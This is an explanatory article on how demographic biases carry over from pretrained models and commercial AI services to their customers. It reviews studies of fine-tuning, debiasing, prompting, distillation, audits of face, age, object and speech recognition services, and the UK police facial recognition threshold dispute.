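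The starting networks differed as well. In the CelebA experiment by Salman and colleagues, the network had already learned to judge age, partly by using sex as a shortcut, and the new task was also to judge age. Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned to recognise sex and then had to learn something else. A network that already has a workable shortcut makes smaller errors at the start of training, and smaller errors change the weights less at each step. This may have preserved the shortcut, although neither study tested this.

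Freezing the earlier layers does not always prevent a customer from reducing the bias either. Wang and Russakovsky cite research by Kirichenko and colleagues in which retraining just the last layer helped networks stop relying on misleading clues. This result suggests that the frozen layers had kept the useful clues sufficiently separate from the misleading ones. In the comparable experiment, Kirichenko's team had about 130,000 CelebA pictures, over a hundred times as many as the 1,024 above.

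### Classifiers built on a provider's embeddings

Some providers sell embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text or picture. The customer sends its examples, gets an embedding for each, and trains a small classifier on the embeddings, perhaps to sort job applications. The parameters that produced the embeddings stay with the provider, so the customer's training cannot change them.

Salman and colleagues point out that training only the last layer is equivalent to training a linear classifier on the numbers from the layer before it. This suggests that a customer who trains a classifier on a provider's embeddings is in the same position as one who freezes the earlier layers, and that balancing the customer's own data may leave some of the bias in place. Salman and colleagues did not test commercial embeddings, so the size of the effect in any particular service is unknown. A more complex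 classifier might separate some clues that a linear one can't, but it could not recover a distinction that the embeddings have lost.

### Does it help to correct a language model first?

If biases carry over, a provider might spare its customers trouble by correcting the pretrained model. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* with RoBERTa, a language model that developers fine-tune for tasks such as sorting texts. The two tasks were identifying people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages.

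Before fine-tuning, the researchers tried to remove the associations between occupations and gender from the model's word representations. The correction worked on the pretrained model but had almost no effect on the fine-tuned one. However strong the correction was, the fine-tuned model was 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". Even a model with no pretraining showed much the same pattern of bias after training on the biographies.

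The fine-tuning data explained far more than the pretrained model's bias did. Across occupations, a 10% rise in the share of biographies with "she" was associated with a 6.5% rise in the model's success rate for women relative to men. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as the correction did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. This is consistent with Wang and Russakovsky's finding that large fine-tuning datasets overwrite what a model learned earlier, since RoBERTa was fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of biographies.

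But balancing the fine-tuning data, which had helped with faces, did little here. When Steed and colleagues equalized the number of biographies with "he" and "she" in each occupation, the fine-tuned model's biases barely changed. They point out that this changes the counts but not how the biographies describe men and women. In the toxicity task, deleting comments that mentioned groups such as gay people clearly reduced bias only in models without pretraining. The pretrained model rated the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and the researchers suspect it had learned this from how people use the word online. So pretraining still affected bias, even though correcting the pretrained model did little to reduce it.

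Jin, Barbieri and colleagues had more success with a different correction in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021). They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while penalising the bias, replaced its last layer, and fine-tuned it again on another task with no further correction. The hate speech experiments used posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. In these experiments, the penalty discouraged the model from relying on words for groups, such as "Muslim". The table shows how often the final model correctly accepted harmless New York Times sentences that mentioned such groups.

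| Earlier task → final task | No earlier task | Earlier task without correction | Earlier task with correction | Correction during the final task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gab → other Gab posts | 69% | 75% | 81% | 84% |
| Stormfront → Gab | 72% | 67% | 75% | 81% |
| Gab → Stormfront | 73% | 77% | 81% | 84% |

The earlier correction helped in all three cases, but correcting the final task directly helped more, except for posts in African American English, where the earlier correction worked better. When the task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, the model that had gone through the earlier task was slightly more biased than one that hadn't, even with the correction. Results varied between repeated runs by 10 points or more in some settings, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

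Correcting several biases at once was unreliable, and one combination of methods produced a nearly useless pronoun model in five of six runs. Freezing the corrected layers, which could be expected to preserve the correction, made bias worse in two of three experiments. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model is less able to learn the new task properly and so relies on simple, misleading clues.

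The two language studies may have reached different results because they corrected bias in different ways. Steed and colleagues edited the model's representations, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the model to do a task similar to the later one without relying on the biased clue. The second kind of correction may survive adaptation because the model can reuse what it learned. A provider's claim to have reduced a model's bias is therefore weak evidence about bias in the customer's own task, unless the provider corrected the model on a similar task.

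### Changing the instructions

Customers often adapt a large language model by writing a prompt, which contains instructions and sometimes a few worked examples. The prompt does not change the model's parameters, so any reduction in bias has to come from how the model responds to the prompt.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. Each test sentence mentioned two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to choose which person the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They measured this in two ways, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two possible continuations and by prompting it with a multiple-choice question.

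The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 in every model. It stayed above 0.9 when the prompt included up to 100 worked examples, and was also high when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step. For other sensitive attributes, the lower bound on the correlation ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

A high correlation means that the same occupations stayed skewed in the same directions, but the skew may have shrunk. If prompting halved every gap, the correlation would still be 1. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt reduced the average gap from 22% to 10%. In Falcon 40B, the gap fell only from 29% to 28%.

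Telling the smaller Llama model to avoid bias reduced its average gap only from 28% to 26%, and asking it to reconsider its answers made the gap slightly larger. Two other methods worked better on that model:

- Replacing the occupations with neutral placeholders, asking the question, and then putting the occupations back reduced the gap to about 6%. It also made the model less accurate, and it did much less to break the old pattern in Mistral and Falcon.
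- Opening the prompt with reversed stereotypes, such as a statement that most drummers are women, reduced the gap to 9%. But it did so partly by reversing the direction of the bias, and a version of the method failed to break the pattern in Falcon.

The models date from 2023 and 2024. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning may respond better to such instructions. A customer cannot assume from these results that a prompt that works on one model will work on its successor.

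### Training on text that a model wrote

A bias can also pass to a new model through the training data. Developers who lack examples often have a language model write some. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,600 biographies. The model itself had written up to half of them. The researchers told it to include gender biases in some sets and gave it neutral instructions for one set.

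Adding the model's biographies made it better at identifying men's occupations and worse at identifying women's. The salaries it recommended rose for both sexes, but for most types of bias they rose more for men. The researchers then repeated the process over several rounds using neutral instructions, with fresh, real biographies as half of the data in each round. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and the model eventually became worse at identifying both sexes' occupations.

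Simple copying would not produce this growth. Suppose women are the subjects of 30% of the biographies that a model writes about engineers and 50% of the real ones. An equal mix of the two has 40% women. If a model trained on that mix copied its share, the next mix would have 45%, so the skew would shrink each round. There was also no shortage of women in the text, since Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for most of the professions when given neutral instructions. The bias must have come from something other than the number of women, such as how the biographies described them or what the model had learned in pretraining.

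The direction of the effect also depended on the model. Li and colleagues ran a larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini, using 89,600 biographies, and found that the model-written text raised the salaries recommended for women and lowered those for men. They suggest that the developer's later training for fairness may have made the model favour women, and that the model's own text then reinforced this bias.

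Distillation also uses one model's output to train another. A small "student" model learns to reproduce the answers of a larger "teacher", often so that it can run on a phone. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student can inherit a teacher's persistent errors even with abundant data, because additional answers from the teacher repeat the same mistakes. If those errors are more common for one group, the student will tend to treat that group worse too. But *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that students sometimes amplified the bias left in a partly corrected teacher and sometimes ended up less biased than the teacher.

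A distilled model can also lose good behavior. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, gave small models questions about two people where the text didn't show which person was the right answer, so the correct response was "unknown". Models trained on a teacher model's answers kept a smaller share of their original "unknown" responses, by a few percentage points, than models trained on human answers to the same prompts. This difference appeared only in models that had reliably answered "unknown" before this training.

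Bias scores for these models are easy to misread. When Rath ran each unaltered model twice, up to 27% of its "unknown" responses changed to stereotyped ones by chance, depending on the model. One distilled model's stereotyped answers fell by 20 percentage points on questions where the text identified the right person, mostly because it answered fewer of them. It chose a person in only 60% of cases, compared with 99% before. Among the questions it did answer, stereotyped answers fell by less than five points.

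## What have tests of commercial services found?

Researchers can test a pretrained service without seeing inside it by sending it examples whose correct answers they already know and comparing its errors for different groups of people. This measures the product that customers rent, but researchers can't tell from the results what the provider trained the model on. In the tests described here, they inferred the role of training data from the pattern of errors, from public datasets, or from similar models that they could examine.

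### Guessing sex from a photograph

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known test of this kind. It examined services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. The existing collections of face photos for testing such software contained few dark-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru checked two of them and found that 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. The first collection, released by a US government agency, was meant to be geographically diverse, but darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of it.

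They therefore made a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and because Africa and Europe together would supply people from both ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. About 45% of the people were women and 46% had darker skin.

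Buolamwini and Gebru ran the services in April and May 2017. The table shows how often each one got a person's sex wrong.

| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's service mislabelled about 94 of the 271 darker women (35%) but only one of the 385 lighter men. A customer could not have inferred this gap from the service's overall accuracy of 88%. Separate figures for sex and for skin colour would also have hidden part of the problem, since the error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people.

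The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would mean the share of faces labelled female that belonged to men. But the published figures are consistent with each other only if they are the share of each group that the service got wrong, which is how people usually read them. The published 6.0% error rate for lighter women at Face++ is probably a mistake, because the service's 4.7% error rate for all lighter faces implies about 10%.

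The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones and varied less in pose, so picture quality might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at only the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included 91 lighter-skinned people. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 24% at Microsoft, 36% at Face++ and 33% at IBM. Microsoft's service made no mistakes on the other three groups.

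The test could not establish the cause because the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with certain face shapes or ways of presenting oneself as a woman, and that these, rather than skin colour itself, were under-represented in the training data. Face++ made almost no mistakes on darker men, which fits that suggestion better than a simple difficulty with dark skin.

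The threshold may also have contributed to the higher error rates for women. If a service calls a face male whenever it is unsure, it will get most men right and make most of its mistakes on women. Face++ had an error rate of 21.3% for women and 0.7% for men, as one would expect from such a service. A different threshold might have spread the errors more evenly between the sexes, but customers could not change the thresholds the companies had set. A different threshold would have helped less at IBM, whose service also misclassified 12% of darker-skinned men.

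These figures describe products from the spring of 2017, and they concern a different task from the face matching that NIST tests.

### Guessing age

Lewicki and colleagues tested age-estimation services for similar hidden gaps. They sent photographs from UTKFace, a public collection, to Amazon, Baidu, Face++ and Microsoft, and calculated the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the estimates were too high or too low.

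They saw no obvious differences by race alone. Amazon's average error, for example, was 8.4 years for Asian people, 9.2 for Black people, 7.9 for Indian people and 7.2 for white people. They then separated people under 60 from older people.

| Service | Asian, under 60 | Asian, 60 and over | Black, under 60 | Black, 60 and over | White, under 60 | White, 60 and over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
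| Amazon | 4.87 | 19.98 | 6.31 | 18.50 | 5.34 | 16.75 |
| Baidu | 3.69 | 10.78 | 5.44 | 15.72 | 5.46 | 14.94 |
| Face++ | 6.07 | 8.82 | 8.52 | 9.44 | 9.08 | 6.99 |
| Microsoft | 3.44 | 11.22 | 4.33 | 11.17 | 4.19 | 11.21 |

Amazon's error for Asian people rose from under 5 years to almost 20. The average for all Asian people had hidden this because only about 23% of them were 60 or over:

0.77 × 4.87 + 0.23 × 19.98 ≈ 8.3 years

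Lewicki and colleagues report that every service did worse on older people, but their figures show that Face++ was more accurate for older white people than for younger white people.

Face++ had its worst results on children. Its average error for those under 15 was over 13 years for both Black and white children but only 3 years for Asian children. Amazon and Microsoft also did best on Asian children, so the Chinese company's training data may not be the reason, even though the pattern resembles NIST's results for face matching. Perhaps many of the Asian children in the collection were babies, whose age is easy to guess within a year or two.

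Lewicki and colleagues attribute the errors to unrepresentative data, but they could not inspect the training sets. The choice of loss function could also produce some of the pattern. As with the blurred faces, squared error pulls uncertain guesses towards the average, which would be too low for most old people. More photographs of old people would reduce this effect but might not remove it.

The errors matter more to some customers than to others. An off-licence that wants to stop teenagers buying alcohol would hardly notice if the service estimated a 75-year-old's age as 55. A company that used the same service to offer pensioners a discount would wrongly refuse many of them.

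Baidu and Face++ also sold services that score people's beauty. Nobody could calculate an error rate for these scores, because there are no correct answers to compare them with. Face++ returned one score meant to reflect men's opinion and another meant to reflect women's, while Baidu returned a single score.

### Recognising household objects

A service can also work badly for some people even when the pictures show no people. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used photographs from Dollar Street, a project that documents how families with different incomes live. The photographs came from 264 homes in 54 countries and showed 117 kinds of thing, such as soap, spices and toothbrushes. The project also recorded each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices.

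In February 2019, the researchers sent the pictures to services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM. They also tested a sixth system trained only on public data. Each system returned a list of labels for each picture, and human judges counted the answer as correct if any of the top five labels matched the object.

Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500. Average accuracy across the six systems was about 15 percentage points higher for pictures from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Microsoft's labels for a bar of soap in a Nepalese home included "cheese" and "bread", and the other services also labelled it as food. For a soap dispenser in a British home, most of the services at least gave a label related to bathrooms.

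Dish soap looks different in different countries, and families without a bathroom keep their toothbrushes elsewhere. A model that has learned to recognise a toothbrush partly from the sink behind it will do worse in those homes. The link between toothbrushes and sinks is a spurious correlation, which means it holds in the training data but not where the customer uses the model.

The evidence about training data is better here than for faces, though still indirect. DeVries and colleagues checked where photographs in three popular public datasets came from, using locations recorded on the photo-sharing site Flickr where available. Africa, India, China and South-East Asia supplied far fewer photographs than their populations would suggest. The researchers did not know whether the commercial services used these datasets, but the system trained on public data showed the same pattern as the five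 commercial ones, which makes a common cause more plausible.

The way the datasets' makers searched for pictures may also have mattered. They usually started with a list of English words and collected images that people had tagged with them. When DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for the same things in English and in Hindi, the pictures of weddings and spices, for example, were visibly different. Collecting more pictures with the English words would not fix this.

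Some of the measured gap may come from the test itself. Dollar Street labels certain objects by how a family uses them, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home can be a pot that keeps things cool. A service that correctly called it a pot would not have matched the label. All the judges also lived in the United States, although the researchers believe this made little difference.

### Transcribing speech

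Companies rent out speech recognition for captions, dictation and telephone systems. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Here N is the number of words the person said, S is the number the software replaced, D is the number it left out, and I is the number it added. If someone says "she is going to call the bank on Monday morning" and the software writes "she going to call the tank on Monday morning", it dropped one word and replaced another, so the word error rate is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%.

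*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The 73 Black speakers came from Princeville, North Carolina; Rochester, New York; and Washington, DC. The 42 white speakers came from Sacramento and Humboldt County in California. The researchers picked 2,141 short clips from each group, 19.8 hours in total, with similar distributions of speaker age, speaker sex and clip length.

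The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple had the highest, at 45% and 23%. Black men had an error rate of 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

Average error rates understate the difference for someone who needs a usable transcript. The services got more than half the words wrong on 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips. If a transcript with that many errors is useless, Black speakers were about 14 times as likely to get a useless transcript, although their average error rate was less than twice that of white speakers.

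#### Pronunciation or vocabulary?

A speech recogniser of that period typically had two parts. An acoustic model, trained on recordings, identified the sounds a person made, and a language model, trained on text, estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Either could have caused the gap, and fixing each would require different training data.

Koenecke and colleagues first checked whether Black speakers used words missing from the services' vocabularies. They listed every word each service produced in the test. For Google, this list covered 98.7% of the words Black speakers said and 98.6% of the words white speakers said, so vocabulary could not explain the gap.

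The researchers could not examine the companies' language models, so they used three public ones, including GPT-2, and measured their perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, and is roughly the number of plausible next words under the model. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers, so it predicted the Black speakers' words better. One likely reason is that the Black speakers used fewer different words.

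Despite that average, GPT-2 had difficulty with sentences that leave out "is" or "are", as African American English often does. Its perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" but only 67 for "he's a pastor". Such sentences were too rare in these interviews to outweigh the rest.

The last test compared 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that Black and white speakers of the same sex and similar age had said word for word.

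| Service | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Since the words were identical, the difference had to come from the sound. The researchers conclude that the acoustic models were at fault, and the phrases are good evidence for this. They also conclude that the "likely cause" was too little training audio from Black speakers, but this is an inference, because nobody outside the companies knew whose voices were in the training data.

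Differences in the recordings could have contributed to the gap. The Black speakers lived in the east of the country and the white speakers in California, and the Princeville interviews were on cassette tapes from 2004. But the Washington interviews were digital, and the median error rate there was still 31%, compared with 18% in Sacramento and 15% in Humboldt County. In Rochester, where the speakers used the fewest features of African American English, the median was 20%. This suggests that the higher error rates for Black speakers had more to do with dialect than with race itself.

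*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) complicates the conclusion about grammar. It tested five speech recognition models on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers, comparing the effect of a missing "is" or "are" with that of a shortened ending, as when "test" becomes "tes". The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than the shortened ending, which mostly caused mistakes in the word itself. When both occurred, their effects roughly added up, so a mistake on one did not seem to make the other much worse.

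Larger or better-trained versions of the same model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. Mojarad and Tang recommend training on these features instead of just adding more speech. They also cite research on Irish in which models trained on equal amounts of each dialect still recognised some dialects better than others, much as balanced face datasets failed to equalise errors between races.

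#### Repeating the test on commercial services

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, controlled for region by using only speakers from Washington State. They had 16 people, four each from African American, white, Mexican American and Yakama (a Native American nation) backgrounds, read words aloud in the sentence "write ___ today". They ran the tests in 2022.

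| Service | African American | White | Mexican American | Yakama |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |

The average error rate was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers, a smaller gap than in 2020. IBM's service had no gap between these two groups but did much worse on Mexican Americans. These results don't show that the services had improved, because reading single words is a different task from talking in an interview. Each group also had only four people, so a single speaker could shift the average a lot. Three people with an error rate of 15% and one with 35% would average 20%.

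Scott and colleagues linked many of the errors to vowels. For example, many people in the region pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, but African American speakers often pronounce them differently. The researchers matched the sounds in a recording with the usual pronunciation of each word the service wrote. This method shows where errors occur but not how the service produced them.

*Decoding disparities* describes a harder test, on conversations between patients and nurses in home healthcare. The average word error rate was 59% for Amazon's general transcription service, 62% for its medical version, and 84% for Whisper, a downloadable model from OpenAI. All three transcribed white patients more accurately than Black patients, but the error rates were too high to give a reliable record of what either group told the nurse.

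### Which gaps have narrowed

Speech recognition has become much more accurate since 2020, but whether the gap between groups has narrowed depends on the measure used. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) gives word error rates for nine models, five of which are in the table. These are downloadable models rather than rented services, but they show how a gap can change as models improve.

| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
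|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| wav2vec2-large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 points | 1.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Granite Speech 8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 points | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen | 11.7% | 4.9% | 6.8 points | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

The gap between error rates for Black and white speakers was almost two-thirds smaller with Qwen3-ASR than with wav2vec2, the oldest of these models. But Qwen3-ASR made three times as many errors on Black speakers as on white speakers, while wav2vec2 made 1.6 times as many. Whisper had the smallest gap, but Qwen3-ASR was more accurate for both groups, so a customer who chose Whisper for its smaller gap would give Black speakers worse transcripts. Whisper's error rate for white speakers was also almost three times its 3.3% rate for Asian speakers.

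Differences between accents have persisted. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, most of them downloadable, on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that the systems transcribed worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern English and Irish speakers, to 26 points, between American and Vietnamese-accented readers of *The Little Prince*.

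The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the Irish recordings, it grew again with each of the latest releases, until the newest system's gap was about the average for the whole period. Newer systems sometimes did far worse than older ones. A Meta model designed to cover many more languages had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than that of the system before it on one set of recordings from speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language.

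Metzger and colleagues attribute much of this to what developers test. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the reports that accompanied these systems accounted for different accents. A developer will quickly notice if a new model gets worse at standard American English but may miss a decline in Nkore-accented English. Scarce training data may also contribute, since a developer who never measures an accent has little reason to collect recordings of it. Choosing the worst accent in each set makes the gaps larger than a typical speaker would experience.

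The newest results for closed commercial products are for voice assistants, which answer spoken questions directly. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of comprehension questions correctly when the voice had a general American accent and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent. A second closed model scored 94.6% and 89.8%. The differences in accuracy are small, but both models made about 1.9 times as many mistakes with the Mandarin accent. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found nearly the same ratio of errors between Black and white speakers, though on a different task and with much higher error rates.

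*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 recorded AI incidents with company disclosures, rates the 2020 speech gap as undisclosed by Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, both before and after the study that found it.

For the other services, the evidence is too old to show whether the gaps have narrowed. The results for household objects are from 2019, and Lewicki and colleagues published their age estimates in 2023. Providers can replace a model at any time without telling customers, so these results may not describe the services the same companies offer today.

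## Why do customers inherit biases that they can neither see nor remove?

A customer that finds one of these gaps in a rented service usually can't repair it. The provider holds the training data, builds one model for all its customers, chooses the default settings and decides when to replace the model.

### No access to the data or the parameters

Suppose an insurer rents speech recognition for its telephone line and notices that the service gets twice as many words wrong for callers from one region. The cause could be too few recordings of that accent, poor transcripts or a model that isn't flexible enough. The insurer sees only the errors, so it cannot tell which. Separating the causes as Chen, Johansson and Sontag did would require retraining the model on different samples, which only the provider could do. Even if the insurer guessed correctly, it could not change the training data or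 the model.

Many customers never notice the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a false positive rate of 10% in one group and 5% in another, an organisation needs about 430 truly negative cases from each group, all with verified answers. If the smaller group makes up one case in 20, the organisation has to check about 8,600 cases. Lewicki and colleagues note that providers advertise their services to businesses with no machine learning skills, which are poorly placed to run such a test. They add that most research on fairness assumes that whoever finds a bias can also change the model or its data.

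### One model for every customer

Lewicki and colleagues argue that fairness depends on where and how people use a model, while providers sell the same model to everyone.

Customers serve different populations, so the same model can have a different error rate for each of them. Suppose a service has an error rate of 2% for group A and 20% for group B. If B makes up 5% of the provider's test data, the provider will measure an overall error rate of 2.9%. A customer whose users are 60% B will get an error rate of 12.8%.

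Customers also have different purposes. The makers of a children's game may want software that blocks any comment about sex. The same software would silence users of a forum where gay teenagers ask for advice. The provider cannot foresee every use, and some harms appear only in a particular one. Lewicki and colleagues therefore think that a general service cannot feasibly account for every concern about bias.

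A customer would not necessarily do better by training its own model. A small firm that built its own speech recogniser would probably have fewer recordings and specialists than Google, and its recogniser might work less well for some groups. When a provider fixes a fault, every customer benefits, but until then the fault affects all of them.

Default thresholds cause similar trouble. Many services return a score with a suggested threshold, which determines which kind of mistake will be more common. A company that uses face matching to open a door may prefer to turn away some employees rather than admit a stranger. Police looking for a murderer may accept many wrong suggestions to avoid missing the right one. A customer that keeps the default accepts the provider's judgement about which mistakes matter more, and to choose a better threshold it again needs test cases from every group.

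### Versions that change, and versions that don't

A customer that has tested a service knows only how one version behaved. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) collected a dataset called *HAPI* to track how services change over time. Between 2020 and 2022 they repeatedly sent the same images, recordings and texts to services from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and stored the answers. Accuracy changed noticeably in some cases, and some updates made it worse.

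An update can also improve the average while harming a group. If the error rate falls from 5% to 4% for the 90% of users in group A and rises from 10% to 15% for the rest, the overall rate falls from 5.5% to 5.1%, and the provider would see an improvement. An update can make a customer's threshold unsuitable too, because a score of 0.8 from the new model may not mean what it meant before.

Some customers keep using software long after its developer has improved it. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a face recognition algorithm from the German company Cognitec in 2011 and stopped using it in 2025 without ever updating it, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. British police use a Cognitec version released in 2020.

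### The British police database

British police forces share intelligence through the Police National Database, which lets officers compare a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with about 19 million police photographs of people in custody. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, reports that searches rose from nearly 20,000 in 2021 to 85,000 in 2022, after an upgrade of the algorithm. Forces now make about 25,000 searches a month.

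The Home Office, the interior ministry, buys the software for all the police forces. Although the software is a licensed product, a local force is in much the same position as a customer of a cloud service. It did not choose the algorithm, and one chief constable sets the threshold for every force on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council.

#### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, which published it as *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. These included roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white).

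In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's own photograph was in the database, and with no threshold the software ranked it first in all but three. Another 3,914 searches were for volunteers who were not in the database, so any match was false. The table shows the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one match above the threshold, and how often the software found volunteers who were in the database.

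| | False match, 0.7 | False match, 0.8 | False match, 0.9 | Correct match, 0.8 | Correct match, 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |

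At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black people produced false matches far more often than searches for white people, and nearly all of that difference came from Black women. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches, but the software then missed 13% of Black people who were in the database and only 2% of Asian people.

The exact ratios are uncertain because the standard error for white people at 0.8 is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if one volunteer had accounted for all the false matches. But the difference between white people and the other two groups is much too large to be due to chance.

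A false match harms someone in the database, who becomes a possible suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnic group. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if searches followed the demographic pattern of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men would be 27% of the top false matches, though they account for about 7% of the arrests. White men, who account for 69% of the arrests, would be 29%. Asian men are overrepresented partly because the test database has equal numbers of each group, and they would be 19% even with no threshold.

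Those equal numbers also mean that the groups' different false match rates cannot come from having more photographs of one group to search. Under-representation in Cognitec's training data is an obvious possible cause, but the laboratory could not confirm this because it did not examine that data. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had greatly reduced bias. In NIST's tests, Cognitec's false match rate for West African women over 65, the worst-affected group, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 version to 0.5% for one submitted in 2024. Cognitec may have changed the data, the algorithm or both.

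Police searches are also harder than laboratory searches. The police database is about 100 times as large, and the laboratory used volunteers' photographs that were mostly sharp and well lit.

#### The argument over the threshold

Wilding and Boffey, citing internal documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that their council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council restored the old threshold the following month.

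Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database, said in a statement published by DESIblitz that the council had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience is a weak reason to override people's rights.

The reported figures count potential matches, not correct ones, so they don't show how many good leads the police lost. Three-quarters of the searches that used to give a result stopped giving one, but on the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. Most of the lost leads in real searches may have been false. Alternatively, blurred pictures may get lower scores even when the match is right, in which case the police lost many good leads. A threshold of 0.85 might have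 been a compromise. At that setting, the software still found 97.4% of the volunteers who were in the database, and the false match rate for Black women was 1.2%.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they now use. Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the share of correct matches at the operational setting at over 99%, which suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, based on the laboratory's figures. The same document describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

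#### Who knew, and when

According to a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, *Police* (Jones, 2026), the Home Office received draft findings in March 2024 and ministers learned of the bias that October. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published it in December 2025.

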